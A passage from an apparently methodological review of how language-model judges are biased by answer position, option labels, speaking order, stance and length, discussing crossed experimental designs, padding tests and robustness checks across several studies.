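The comparison is weaker than the other two because it is between different debates. Pro usually opens on debate.org, so the debates that Pro closed are unusual and may differ in topic, length or the skill of the users. The comparison also can't distinguish a bias for the side that closes from a bias against the side that opens, because with one speech per side in each round, the side that closes is always the side that didn't open.

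Balancing by audience vote helps, but how well it works depends on the voters. If they favoured the last speaker, a side that closed and won needed less convincing arguments than a side that opened and won. A fair judge would then lean slightly toward the openers in the balanced set, and the gap would understate the judge's bias. On the other hand, having the last word may help people argue better. A handful of votes is a noisy measure of that advantage, so some of it could survive the balancing and inflate the gap. We can't tell from the study which effect is larger.

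Human judges in the detective-story debates of Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues favoured the side that spoke first, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured the side that spoke last. The researchers balanced whether the correct side spoke first or second, so speaking order was unrelated to which side was right. The human judges chose correctly 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without manipulated speeches, the figures were 75% and 32%, from 72 judgments. Side A always spoke first, however, so a preference for the letter A could explain part of the difference.

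*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) ran a related test on newer models in law, reversing the order of the two parties and their arguments together. It found a significant positional preference in eight judge models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no significant preference, choosing the party presented first 51.3% of the time, but the reversal still changed its decision in 11.2% of trials. Because the names and arguments moved together, these results combine the effects of slot and argument order.

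### What remains for stance

To test for stance bias, Liu, Liu and He randomised both the labels (A/B and 1/−1) and the slots on the balanced set. The effects of slot, label and closing side should then cancel out on average, so any remaining lean should reflect a preference for Pro or Con. They report that GPT-3.5 leaned toward Pro and GPT-4 toward Con. They suggest that GPT-3.5 may tend to agree with the motion, similar to confirmation bias.

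The study's other counts allow a rough check. With A/B labels and fixed slots, GPT-4 judged Pro the winner of 652 debates. Shuffling the slots raised that count by a net 48, and swapping the letters added another 32. Averaged over the two ways of assigning the letters, Pro won about 55% of the debates. The same calculation gives 49% with 1/−1 labels. For GPT-3.5, it gives 56% with A/B labels and 51% with 1/−1 labels. The calculation assumes that the GPT-4 counts by closing side come from runs with fixed slots, as the GPT-3.5 counts do.

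On these figures, GPT-3.5 still leans toward Pro, though only slightly when the labels are numbers. GPT-4's lean toward Con nearly disappears with numbers and reverses with letters. The contrast between the two models is therefore the study's least secure finding. Even a solid result would show only that a judge disagrees with debate.org's voters in one direction, and those voters may have had a stance bias of their own.

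### Symbols or slots in multiple-choice tests

Label and position are also hard to separate when language models take multiple-choice exams, because the option labelled A is also listed first. Researchers have argued about this problem for longer in exams than in debates, and they still disagree.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, attributed models' bias in multiple-choice questions mainly to the option letters. They tested 20 models and measured how much each one's accuracy depended on which letter was correct, using the standard deviation of recall. Recall is the share of questions that the model gets right when a given letter is correct, and the standard deviation measures how much that share varies across letters. It is zero when the model is equally accurate for every letter.

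On MMLU, a large exam benchmark, GPT-3.5 scored 5.5. The researchers then shuffled the letters, so the options might be labelled B, D, A, C. Each letter could now appear in any position, so a preference for a position should no longer make one letter do better than another. The score fell only slightly, to 5.1. When they removed the letters and had GPT-3.5 write out its chosen option, the score fell to 1.0.

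Removing the letters also changed how the models answered, however. GPT-3.5 had to write a whole option instead of one character, and for the open models, the researchers compared how probable each option's text was. The results also varied by model. Llama-30B kept a marked imbalance without letters, and for two Llama 2 models the imbalance grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues conclude that position bias exists but is irregular.

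Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) repeated the shuffling test on 11 models in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, a study of how small changes reorder model leaderboards. The change in imbalance varied so much between models that they call the test inconclusive as evidence against position bias. They then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order. The models still had preferences, and shuffling the symbols changed those preferences unpredictably. They could not work out how much each source contributed.

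More recently, Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the answer options from a Ukrainian exam for judges with the questions hidden. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits, compared with 25% for an even spread. How often it chose the last option varied more, from 31% to 48%. Ovcharov concludes that the bias depends more on position than on the symbols.

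But all three sets of symbols stayed in their natural order. A model that avoided the first symbol in a series, such as "A" or "1", would give the same results as one that avoided the first slot. The M/N test suggests this is a real possibility. Ruling it out would require labels that are out of order or have no natural order.

### Four arrangements instead of two

With two candidates, the clean solution is simple. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, a method for correcting the verdicts of pairwise judges, set out all four ways to combine two slots with two labels. For candidates X and Y they are:

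| Arrangement | Listed first | Listed second | Change from arrangement 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: X | B: Y | none |
| 2 | B: Y | A: X | slots only |
| 3 | B: X | A: Y | labels only |
| 4 | A: Y | B: X | both (the ordinary swap) |

The log-odds model from the previous section shows what this gains. Let θ be the judge's preference for X and β its preference for the first slot, as before, and add λ for its preference for the letter A. The log-odds of choosing X are then:

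> Arrangement 1: 2θ + 2β + 2λ
>
> Arrangement 2: 2θ − 2β + 2λ
>
> Arrangement 3: 2θ + 2β − 2λ
>
> Arrangement 4: 2θ − 2β − 2λ

The ordinary swap compares arrangements 1 and 4, which differ by 4(β + λ), so it measures only the sum of the two biases. A judge with β = 0.4 and λ = −0.4 would pass this test, but its biases would reappear if the labels changed. Comparing arrangements 1 and 2 isolates β, and comparing 1 and 3 isolates λ. The remaining arrangement provides a check. If slot and label act independently, the log-odds for arrangements 1 and 4 add up to the same total as those for 2 and 3. If the totals differ, the two factors interact.

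*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested these exchanges on six exam benchmarks. Winogrande, which has two options per question, is the closest to pairwise judging. The table gives the share of questions on which the model's answer changed.

| Model | Labels exchanged | Slots exchanged | Ordinary swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
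| GPT-3.5 | 22.1% | 29.8% | 40.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 15.1% | 45.6% | 61.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 23.9% | 10.3% | 34.6% |

The 7B Llama model nearly always picked the option in a particular slot, while the 13B model nearly always picked the option with a particular letter. The two models look identical in the ordinary swap, so it doesn't reveal this difference. Relabelling the options would have done almost nothing to reduce the 7B model's bias, and neither would reordering them for the 13B model.

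The three commercial models were more sensitive to slots than to labels in 17 of 18 cases across the six benchmarks, with PaLM 2 on Winogrande the exception. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5's bias came mostly from the letters, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-3.5 and measured different things. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, as a flip rate does. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues used the standard deviation of recall, which measures only a consistent lean, as net bias does. Both findings could hold if changing the slots altered many answers in no particular direction while the letters caused most of the lean.

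Li, Chu and colleagues also tried correcting for each factor separately. With gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, the same version that judged the debates, the standard deviation of recall on a benchmark of paired answers was 16.8 without correction. It fell to 10.3 after correcting for "ID tokens", 8.6 after correcting for positions, and 5.5 after correcting for both. For Qwen-72B, the token correction helped slightly more than the position correction. The researchers take this to mean that position bias matters more in some models and token bias in others.

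*CalibraEval* has the four arrangements needed to separate label effects from slot effects, but its one-factor results don't fully separate them. In the paper's notation, the "token" correction compares arrangements 1 and 4, which differ in slots as well as labels. A purely lexical correction would need arrangement 3.

The distinction may matter less for some current models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer from A through D on MMLU. When the models answered directly, accuracy varied by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4. They describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune. Letters and slots moved together, so opposite effects could still cancel. Exam questions also have a right answer that careful reasoning can find, which is often not true of a close debate.

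### The full crossed design

Tests on debates must also vary the closing side, meaning the side that speaks last. Crossing two slots, two labels and two closing sides gives eight cells. The table shows the percentage of debates Con won, using invented results for one judge on a balanced set.

| Con's slot | Con's label | Pro closes | Con closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 39 | 51 |
| First | B | 45 | 57 |
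| Second | A | 47 | 59 |
| Second | B | 53 | 65 |

Each effect is the average of four cells minus the average of the other four. Con wins 56% when listed second and 48% when listed first, a slot effect of 8 points. Being labelled B adds 6 points to Con's win rate, and speaking last adds 12. Con's average over all eight cells is 52%, which leaves a stance bias of 2 points in its favor. Someone who tested only the most natural layout, with Pro listed first as A and Con listed second as B and speaking last, would see Con win 65% and could not tell how much of the 15 points above 50% came from each bias.

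Having all eight cells also shows whether one effect depends on another. Here the second slot adds 8 points in every comparison. If it added 2 points with the letter A and 14 with B, the average would still be 8, but it would be wrong for both letters. This can happen, as GPT-3.5's slot effects on debate.org ranged from 7 to 29 points. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), a system that stages debates to detect misinformation, varied speaker order and side labels in separate experiments on 200 news items. Separate experiments can measure each effect under one setting of the other, but they can't show whether the two effects depend on each other.

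*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) varied the author named on a text independently of its actual source. With two poorly discriminating judges excluded, the displayed name had an estimated effect of 0.47 on the average rating, the real source 0.08 and the interaction −0.02. Only the effect of the displayed name was statistically significant. If name and source had not been varied independently, a preference for the name could have been mistaken for a preference for the writing.

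Each two-way factor added to the design doubles the number of prompts. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Brucks and Toubia that crossed five two-way features of a prompt, giving 32 versions. GPT-4 chose one slot up to 91.67% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions removed the bias. For a debate judge, crossing slot and label takes only four prompts per debate, or 5,200 calls for the 1,300 debates in the balanced set. The four verdicts on one debate are not independent, so the analysis should treat the debate, not the verdict, as the unit.

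Correcting for bias after the fact is no substitute for designing the comparisons to isolate it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that such corrections rest on an assumption about how much of a judge's preference comes from quality and how much from bias. When researchers control how the items appear, as they do with slots and labels, they can design the comparisons so that this split can be estimated from the data.

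Researchers usually don't choose which side speaks last, because the debates already exist. If models write the debates, researchers can assign the speaking order at random, or produce two debates on each motion with the order reversed. With human debates, they could cut the final speech so that the other side has the last word. But one side would then have lost a speech, and any change in the verdict might come from its missing arguments or shorter text.

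## Testing whether length itself sways the judge

The effect of length is harder to isolate than that of position or label, because shortening an answer always removes something from it, while swapping the positions of two answers leaves both texts intact.

A higher win rate for longer texts also doesn't show that length itself sways the judge, because longer answers may be better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that compare answers about images, notes that more informative answers are usually longer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which depends on length. A judge that rewards information will tend to favour longer texts even if length itself has no effect on it.

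As an invented example, suppose two judges compare the same 100 pairs of answers, and the better answer is longer in 70 of them.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the better answer is longer (70 pairs) | 80% | 90% |
| Correct when the better answer is shorter (30 pairs) | 80% | 60% |
| Correct overall | 80% | 81% |
| Longer answer wins | 62% | 75% |
| **Length bias** | 0 | 30 points |

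Judge 1 has no length bias, yet it picks the longer answer 62% of the time. A judge that picked the longer answer only half the time on these pairs would be either guessing or biased toward short answers. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal length bias either, since it is almost the same for both judges.

The last row uses the measure from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, which is the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. This measure needs a trustworthy reference verdict for every pair. If the reference comes from people who overvalue length, some pairs will be in the wrong group. Pairs where the shorter answer is better may also be harder to judge for reasons unrelated to length.

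The mix of pairs also affects a judge's score, because a judge can look accurate by following a feature that usually goes with the right answer. The same study tested a related bias toward the more informative answer. Judges scored above 65% when that answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but only slightly above chance when the researchers raised the share to 50%. Liu, Liu and He avoided the same problem by balancing their debates according to which side spoke last.

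### Correlation and adjustment

The easiest design is to correlate the difference in length with the verdict over many existing pairs. It requires no new texts, but it can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. Judge 1 would show a clear positive correlation, equal to 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 if we record only which answer is longer and the longer answer comes first half the time.

Statistical adjustment tries to remove the part of the correlation that has other causes. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and developers could raise their win rate by making the answers longer. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the correction, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In simplified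 form:

> log-odds of beating the baseline = model + instruction + κ × length difference

The coefficient κ measures how much an answer gains from extra length. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging the predictions gives a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Using this rate raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models, from 0.93 to 0.98.

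The higher correlation is a good reason to use the correction on a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that κ measures only bias. A model's longer answers may contain more content, in which case the regression would remove credit for that content as well as for length. κ also includes the effects of anything else that tends to accompany length, such as headings and bullet points.

Another adjustment uses human ratings to estimate how much higher longer texts should score. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriately language learners phrase things, subtracts the human score from the model's score and regresses the difference on length. Polite requests often need extra words, so a fair rater would also score longer ones somewhat higher. In the tutorial's data, length correlated 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the model's.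 For each additional standard deviation of length, about 9.5 words, the model's score rose by 0.23 scale points relative to the human score.

The data are simulated and the effect was built in, so these results are not evidence about real judges. They do show that the method can recover a bias that the tutorial's earlier checks of reliability and agreement missed. The method also comes close to measuring length bias as defined, with human ratings standing in for what the content warrants. If the human raters overvalue length, though, it measures only how much more the model overvalues it than they do.

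### Editing the texts

An experiment can avoid much of this by padding one text and checking whether the verdict moves. Let θ be the judge's preference for X over Y, as in the earlier sections, and let κ now be the effect of the padding. Averaged over both orders, the log-odds of choosing X are:

> Neither padded: 2θ
>
> X padded: 2θ + 2κ
>
> Y padded: 2θ − 2κ

Subtracting the third line from the second removes θ, so it no longer matters which answer was better to begin with.

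The test measures the effect of one kind of padding, not of length alone, because extra words always change the content too. Elaboration adds information, repetition makes a text tedious, and irrelevant sentences are a flaw. A judge that marks down a padded answer may therefore be right. A κ of zero could mean that length has no effect on the judge, or that a preference for length and a penalty for filler roughly cancel out.

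Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, partly avoid this problem by padding only the worse answer. They had GPT-4o write a correct answer and a subtly flawed one to each of 2,092 questions, then padded the flawed answer to about twice its length without changing which answer was better. A judge passes the length test on a question only if it picks the correct answer both with and without the padding.

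Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most of the study's eight measures, one of which was length. But on a subset of 245 items that at least one judge had got wrong, the best and worst judges on the length test were 74.1 percentage points apart. Selecting items that judges fail widens such gaps, so this figure doesn't describe ordinary use. The pass rate also depends on accuracy as well as length bias, because a judge that misses the flaw in the unpadded version fails too. And the test can't detect a preference for shorter answers, because padding the flawed answer pushes a judge with that preference toward the correct one.

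Padding doesn't work on every benchmark. In MT-Bench and RewardBench, another widely used collection of answer pairs, the two answers usually come from different models and already differ in style. In MT-Bench, people also voted on the original texts, and their votes may no longer apply after a rewrite. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore allow padding only where both answers come from the same model and one is objectively correct, as in JudgeBench. Giving all texts the same length budget, as Zarei and colleagues did with their news summaries, limits the effect of length on the verdict but also makes length bias impossible to measure.

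### Five judges and fifty padded answers

Soumik (2026), whose study shares the title *Judging the Judges* with the one by Shi and colleagues, lengthened some answers and shortened others. Fifty "expansion" pairs each contained a base answer and a version meant to be longer but no better. The shorter texts averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. A fair judge should call these pairs ties. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1.

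Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, which means they preferred the longer text. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so the scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no preference, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is borderline.

In 25 further pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer of about 485 words to roughly 40% of its length. Each of the five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs. Soumik concludes that the preferences in the expansion pairs "cannot be reduced to length-only effects". This doesn't follow for Llama and the two Gemini models, because a judge that always picked the longer text would also choose the complete version every time. The truncation test is still informative about Claude, because it rules out a blanket preference for short answers.

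More seriously, the paper's list of claims still includes a preference for brevity in all five models, which contradicts the expansion scores above. The claim matches an earlier version of the results, in which all five scores were negative. The earlier scoring may have treated the text in the first slot as the longer one in every pair. The longer text was in that slot in only 34 of the 50 pairs, so the scoring would have counted the other 16 backwards.

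Scoring by slot almost certainly produced the apparent preference for brevity. Reversing 16 of 50 pairs can change a score by at most 2 × 16/50 = 0.64. Between the two versions, the scores for Llama, Gemini Pro and Claude rose by exactly 0.64, Gemini Flash's by 0.60 and GPT-4o's by 0.20.

On the same assumption, the two versions also allow a rough estimate for each group of pairs. Let *a* be the preference for the longer text in the 34 pairs where it came first, and *b* the preference in the 16 pairs where it came second:

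> Corrected score = (34a + 16b) / 50
>
> Earlier score = (34a − 16b) / 50

Adding the two equations gives *a*, and subtracting one from the other gives *b*.

| Judge | Earlier score | Corrected score | Estimate for the 34 pairs | Estimate for the 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | +0.18 | +1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.12 | +1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.09 | +0.94 |
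| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.21 | +0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.65 | +1.00 |

Most of the preference for longer texts seems to come from the 16 pairs where the padding failed. Soumik explains that the model's "expansion" in these pairs came out shorter than the base answer, so the longer text is the original and the shorter one is the rewrite. Four of the five judges preferred the original almost every time, possibly because something was wrong with the rewrite. In the 34 pairs where the padding worked, the estimates are much lower, and three of the five are negative.

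The table could also reflect a preference for the second slot, since Claude chose the second text in most pairs of both groups. Soumik measured position bias of at most 0.04, but only with identical answers, and a judge that is allowed to declare a tie can pass that test simply by declaring one.

Another of Soumik's prompts provides a better check. It asks for scores on several criteria and step-by-step reasoning. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and disagreeing verdicts count as a tie, so a judge that chose only by position would produce only ties. With this prompt, the same calculation for the 34 pairs gives about +0.40 for Llama, −0.29 for Claude and almost exactly zero for the other three. The strong preference for the longer text in the 16 pairs remains.

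These estimates are rough. A few of the implied values for the 16 pairs are slightly above 1, which is impossible, so some verdicts must also have changed between the versions. With 34 pairs, the margin of error can reach 0.34, and only Llama's score exceeds that. Soumik has released the individual verdicts, so anyone could score the two groups separately. Until someone does, the evidence that the judges prefer padding is reasonable for Llama and weak for the two Gemini models.

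Soumik's scores also depend on the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26 on the full set of 50 pairs.

### Twenty-one correlations near zero

All five of these judges also appear in the audit by Norman and colleagues, which found almost no length bias in any of its 21 judges. They correlated each judge's verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers, using 2,391 MT-Bench pairs judged in both orders. The correlations ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the lowest, at 0.0011, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.0035.

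Norman and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two model generations. They recommend that people who validate judges with standard pairwise prompts stop giving it a prominent place. They caution that they used only one prompt and one measure, and that the problem may persist in other settings.

These correlations are suspiciously low, though. If we again count only which answer is longer, a correlation of 0.0103 means that the longer answer wins about 50.5% of the time. The judges agreed with the human experts on 79–85% of the pairs that had a human winner. If the experts preferred the longer answer even moderately often, unbiased judges that agreed with them this much should normally show a larger correlation. So either the experts' preferences were almost unrelated to length, or all 21 judges were biased toward shorter answers by just enough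 to cancel the relationship. The first is possible, and correlating the experts' verdicts with length would test it.

Chance alone should also have produced larger values. If the true correlation is zero, the correlation measured on 2,391 pairs has a standard error of about 0.020. Treating the two orders as separate observations lowers it only to 0.014. About a third of the results should then lie more than 0.014 from zero, but none of the 21 do. The results are not independent, because the judges all saw the same pairs and often agreed, but the lack of larger values is still odd.

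An error in combining the two orders could explain it. Suppose X is 100 words longer than Y and the judge picks X both times. With X first, the length difference is +100 and the verdict is "first". With Y first, the verdict becomes "second" and the length difference should become −100. If the calculation keeps +100 for both orders, the two observations cancel, and a judge that always picked the longer answer would show a correlation of zero.

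Only pairs whose verdict changed with the order would then contribute. These judges' verdicts changed on about 10% of MT-Bench pairs on average, so random correlations would have a standard error of roughly 0.0065, which is about the size of the published values.

This fits the numbers but doesn't prove that the error occurred. The paper defines the measure only as the correlation between the length difference and the verdict, and neither that definition nor the settings in the appendix show how Norman and colleagues combined the two orders. They plan to release every verdict, which would allow a direct check. For now, their figures are not good evidence that length bias has disappeared from the judges of 2026.

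### Accuracy by length in debates

In debates, a preference for long arguments can also be confused with difficulty in judging them. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 19 debates, with 242 arguments in total, from DebatePedia, an encyclopedia of arguments for and against various positions. The models read each debate as a numbered list and ranked the arguments by strength, without being told which arguments attacked or supported which.

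The researchers compared these rankings with a formal method called QuAD. It gives every argument the same starting weight, then raises the scores of arguments that others support and lowers the scores of those they attack. Strong supporters and attackers count for more than weak ones. The table shows the rankings' average agreement with QuAD, measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The columns divide the arguments into four groups by length.

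| Prompt | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Three examples | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Three examples with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

With the plain prompt, the models agreed with QuAD best on the shortest arguments and worst on the third group. Agreement was about equally high for all four groups when the prompt included worked examples with reasoning. Sanayei and colleagues call the first pattern a length bias that better prompting reduces.

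But the table measures accuracy at different lengths, not a preference for length. A model that ranked the arguments within each length group perfectly but placed every long argument above every short one would score 1.00 in all four columns despite an extreme length bias. Another model might rank short arguments well and long ones at random, without favouring either length. Its scores would fall as length increased, even though it had no length bias.

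QuAD is also a limited standard for this purpose because it uses only the connections between arguments, not their content. A long argument therefore gets no credit for better evidence, and a model that takes evidence into account could disagree with QuAD for good reasons.

In the same study, the researchers also tested the effect of order on Llama 3 70B by rearranging the arguments while keeping the attack and support relations the same. With the most detailed prompt, the model's average agreement with QuAD on DebatePedia fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Order therefore affected how well the model ranked the arguments, but the drop doesn't show whether the model favoured early or late ones.

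*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also measured accuracy by length, with four newer judges on six datasets. The relationship depended on the dataset, and longer texts were not always harder to judge. When judges compared two texts, the researchers grouped the pairs by average length. This is a reasonable way to study difficulty, but it can't show whether judges prefer the longer text, because the average is the same whichever text is longer.

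A researcher could still use the DebatePedia rankings to test preference by subtracting each argument's QuAD rank from the rank the model gave it, then checking whether the difference grows with length. For debates with a winner, a researcher could directly apply the measure from the start of this section, comparing the judge's accuracy when the winning side wrote more with its accuracy when the winning side wrote less. However, audience votes may have a length bias of their own.

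Padding is also more practical in debates than changing the speaking order, because filler that makes no new claims gives the opponent nothing to answer, so the other speeches can stay as they are. If researchers pad each side in turn and judge every version with the slots and labels exchanged, they can measure the effect of padding separately from the other biases.

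## Robustness checks and held-out data

Before relying on a measured bias, researchers can test it with little effort by changing the procedure (a robustness check) or the texts (held-out data). If all the texts, including the held-out ones, are news summaries, neither test shows whether the bias also appears in debates.

Six robustness checks are worth running on a pairwise judge. The checks on layout and labels come first because changing either can reverse the direction of a bias, which affects how to interpret the results of the later checks.

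| Check | What changes | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Where the prompt puts the source text or question | Treating an effect of the template as a fixed preference for one slot |
| Labels | The letters, numbers or names, and who has which | Treating a preference for a label as a slot effect |
| Tie option | Whether the judge may declare a tie | Treating indifference as bias, or many ties as consistency |
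| Reasoning first | Whether the judge writes an analysis before its verdict | Treating a new, opposite bias as a cure |
| Repeated calls | Nothing | Treating random variation as an effect of order |
| Class balance | How often each side wins in the sample | Treating the base rate as bias, or a bias as accuracy |

### Length and layout in news summaries

Zarei and colleagues ran most of these checks in one study. Four open models each summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. That gave 1,200 swapped pairs per judge in each layout.

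The researchers controlled for length first. In the original drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. They then set each summary a target of 10% of its article's length. A program counted the words in each draft and sent it back with the count until its length was within a tenth of the target. With the new summaries, the longer one won 57% of the time.

The rewriting changed the content as well as the length, so the 17-point difference is not a measure of length bias. The first drafts from GLM-4.5-Air, one of the four models, had a median length of 23% of the target, and a judge could reasonably prefer a fuller summary to one that short.

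In the layout check, the article came either before or after both summaries. The table gives the share of pairs in which a judge that had to pick a winner chose the same slot in both orders of the summaries.

| Judge | Article first: first slot | Article first: second slot | Article last: first slot | Article last: second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
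| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Total flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, which is the first slot when the article comes first and the second when it comes last. DeepSeek showed a very large first-slot bias in one layout and a clear second-slot bias in the other, so a test of either layout alone would have given a result that was correct only for that template. A fixed preference for the letter A can't explain the reversal, since the first summary was labelled A in both layouts.

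The pattern is a bit weaker than "seven of eight" suggests. GPT-OSS-120b's lean with the article last is 148 pairs against 136, which could easily be chance, and GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot in both layouts. Moving the article also changes more than which summary is next to it, because an article placed last separates the second summary from the final instructions. A third layout, with the article between the two summaries, would put both next to it, so the lean should shrink if being next to the article is what matters.

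### Asking for the loser

The basic check for label bias is to swap the labels, as Liu, Liu and He did in their debate study. In a variant, they asked the judge to name the loser. If a judge simply tends to answer "B", that tendency should hurt the side labelled B in this variant instead of helping it.

The only reported result is the change's effect on accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.9%, but GPT-3.5's fell from 82.0% to 37.7%, well below chance. GPT-3.5 must often have named the winner, as if the question had not changed. The variant is therefore useful only with a judge that reliably follows the new instruction.

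### Ties and reasoning by criterion

If judges choose by position when they can't tell two texts apart, a tie option should reduce position bias. Zarei and colleagues found that adding a tie option reduced strict flips, where the judge picks the other text after the order is swapped, in seven of eight settings. But total disagreement, which also includes cases where the judge declares a tie in only one order, rose in six of the eight.

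The tie option also affected judges that hardly used it. With the article first, DeepSeek declared a tie in only one of 1,200 pairs, but its flip rate rose from 53% to 70%. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini declared ties in 0.5% of its verdicts, but its share of first-slot verdicts rose from 37% to 60%. Its bias had shifted from the second slot, next to the article, to the first.

This is probably because the two prompts differ in more than the extra option. The forced-choice prompt tells the judge it must pick a side and choose the one it marginally prefers if the two seem close. The tie prompt omits that instruction.

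The researchers then had the judges compare the summaries separately on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. In one version, the judge first wrote an analysis of each summary on its own, without naming a winner. The table gives total disagreement, with the article first and then with the article last.

| Judge | Plain question, no ties | By criterion, no ties | With ties | With analysis | With both |
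|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0 / 45.9% | 73.8 / 82.2% | 44.7 / 61.1% | 61.6 / 63.2% | 36.0 / 36.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1 / 48.6% | 40.3 / 49.9% | 32.1 / 52.8% | 26.7 / 34.5% | 18.2 / 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2 / 23.7% | 32.8 / 34.1% | 19.1 / 21.8% | 40.9 / 39.2% | 11.4 / 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2 / 32.7% | 40.3 / 37.5% | 35.6 / 48.0% | 45.1 / 30.9% | 18.1 / 13.0% |

Of the four by-criterion versions, the one combining ties and analysis had the lowest disagreement in all eight settings. Either change alone sometimes increased disagreement. The researchers report that the combination cut it by 44–65%.

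That figure uses as its baseline the bare version by criterion, which was less consistent than the plain question in seven of eight settings. Compared with the plain question, the combination still helps in seven settings, but it raises GPT-4o-mini's disagreement from 28% to 36% when the article comes first. This comparison is rough, because the versions by criterion ask about four qualities instead of one and replace the letters A and B with numbers.

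Much of the improvement comes from ties. With both changes, the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons and declared a tie both times in 51–67%. The median disagreement between the two orders was 4% for fluency and 43% for informativeness. When GPT-4o-mini picked a winner in both orders, the two picks differed 42–51% of the time, about as often as random picks would.

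### When reasoning hides a bias

Liu, Liu and He ran a small pilot in which GPT-3.5 had to explain its evaluation before naming the winner of a debate. Earlier work had reported that this reduces position bias, and Liu, Liu and He wanted to know whether the explanation removes the bias or adds another in the opposite direction.

This invented example shows why the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the judge gives Con 5 more points when its label comes second and 5 fewer when it comes first. The table shows Con's share of wins on a balanced set.

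| Prompt | Con listed first | Con listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 45% | 55% |
| Reasoning removes the slot effect | 50% | 50% |
| Reasoning adds a lean toward Pro | 40% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, the two kinds of reasoning look equally good. The pilot always listed Con second, so it had only that column.

With the reasoning prompt, GPT-3.5 chose Pro more often than in the run with shuffled slots. If reasoning had only removed the slot effect, the two runs should have matched. Liu, Liu and He think a new lean toward Pro is the more likely explanation, but they leave the question open. Running the reasoning prompt again with Con listed first would help settle it, because the results would change only if a slot effect remained.

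### What repeated calls can and can't settle

The noise level from identical calls helps show how much of the change in other checks is also noise. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, switching between the forced-choice and tie prompts changed 24.4% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, counting only cases where it chose a winner under both prompts with the article last. Identical calls changed 1.6–2.6%, so nearly all of the change came from the wording. For GPT-OSS-120b, switching prompts changed 16.7% of verdicts and identical calls changed 12.0–14.9%, so most of the change was noise.

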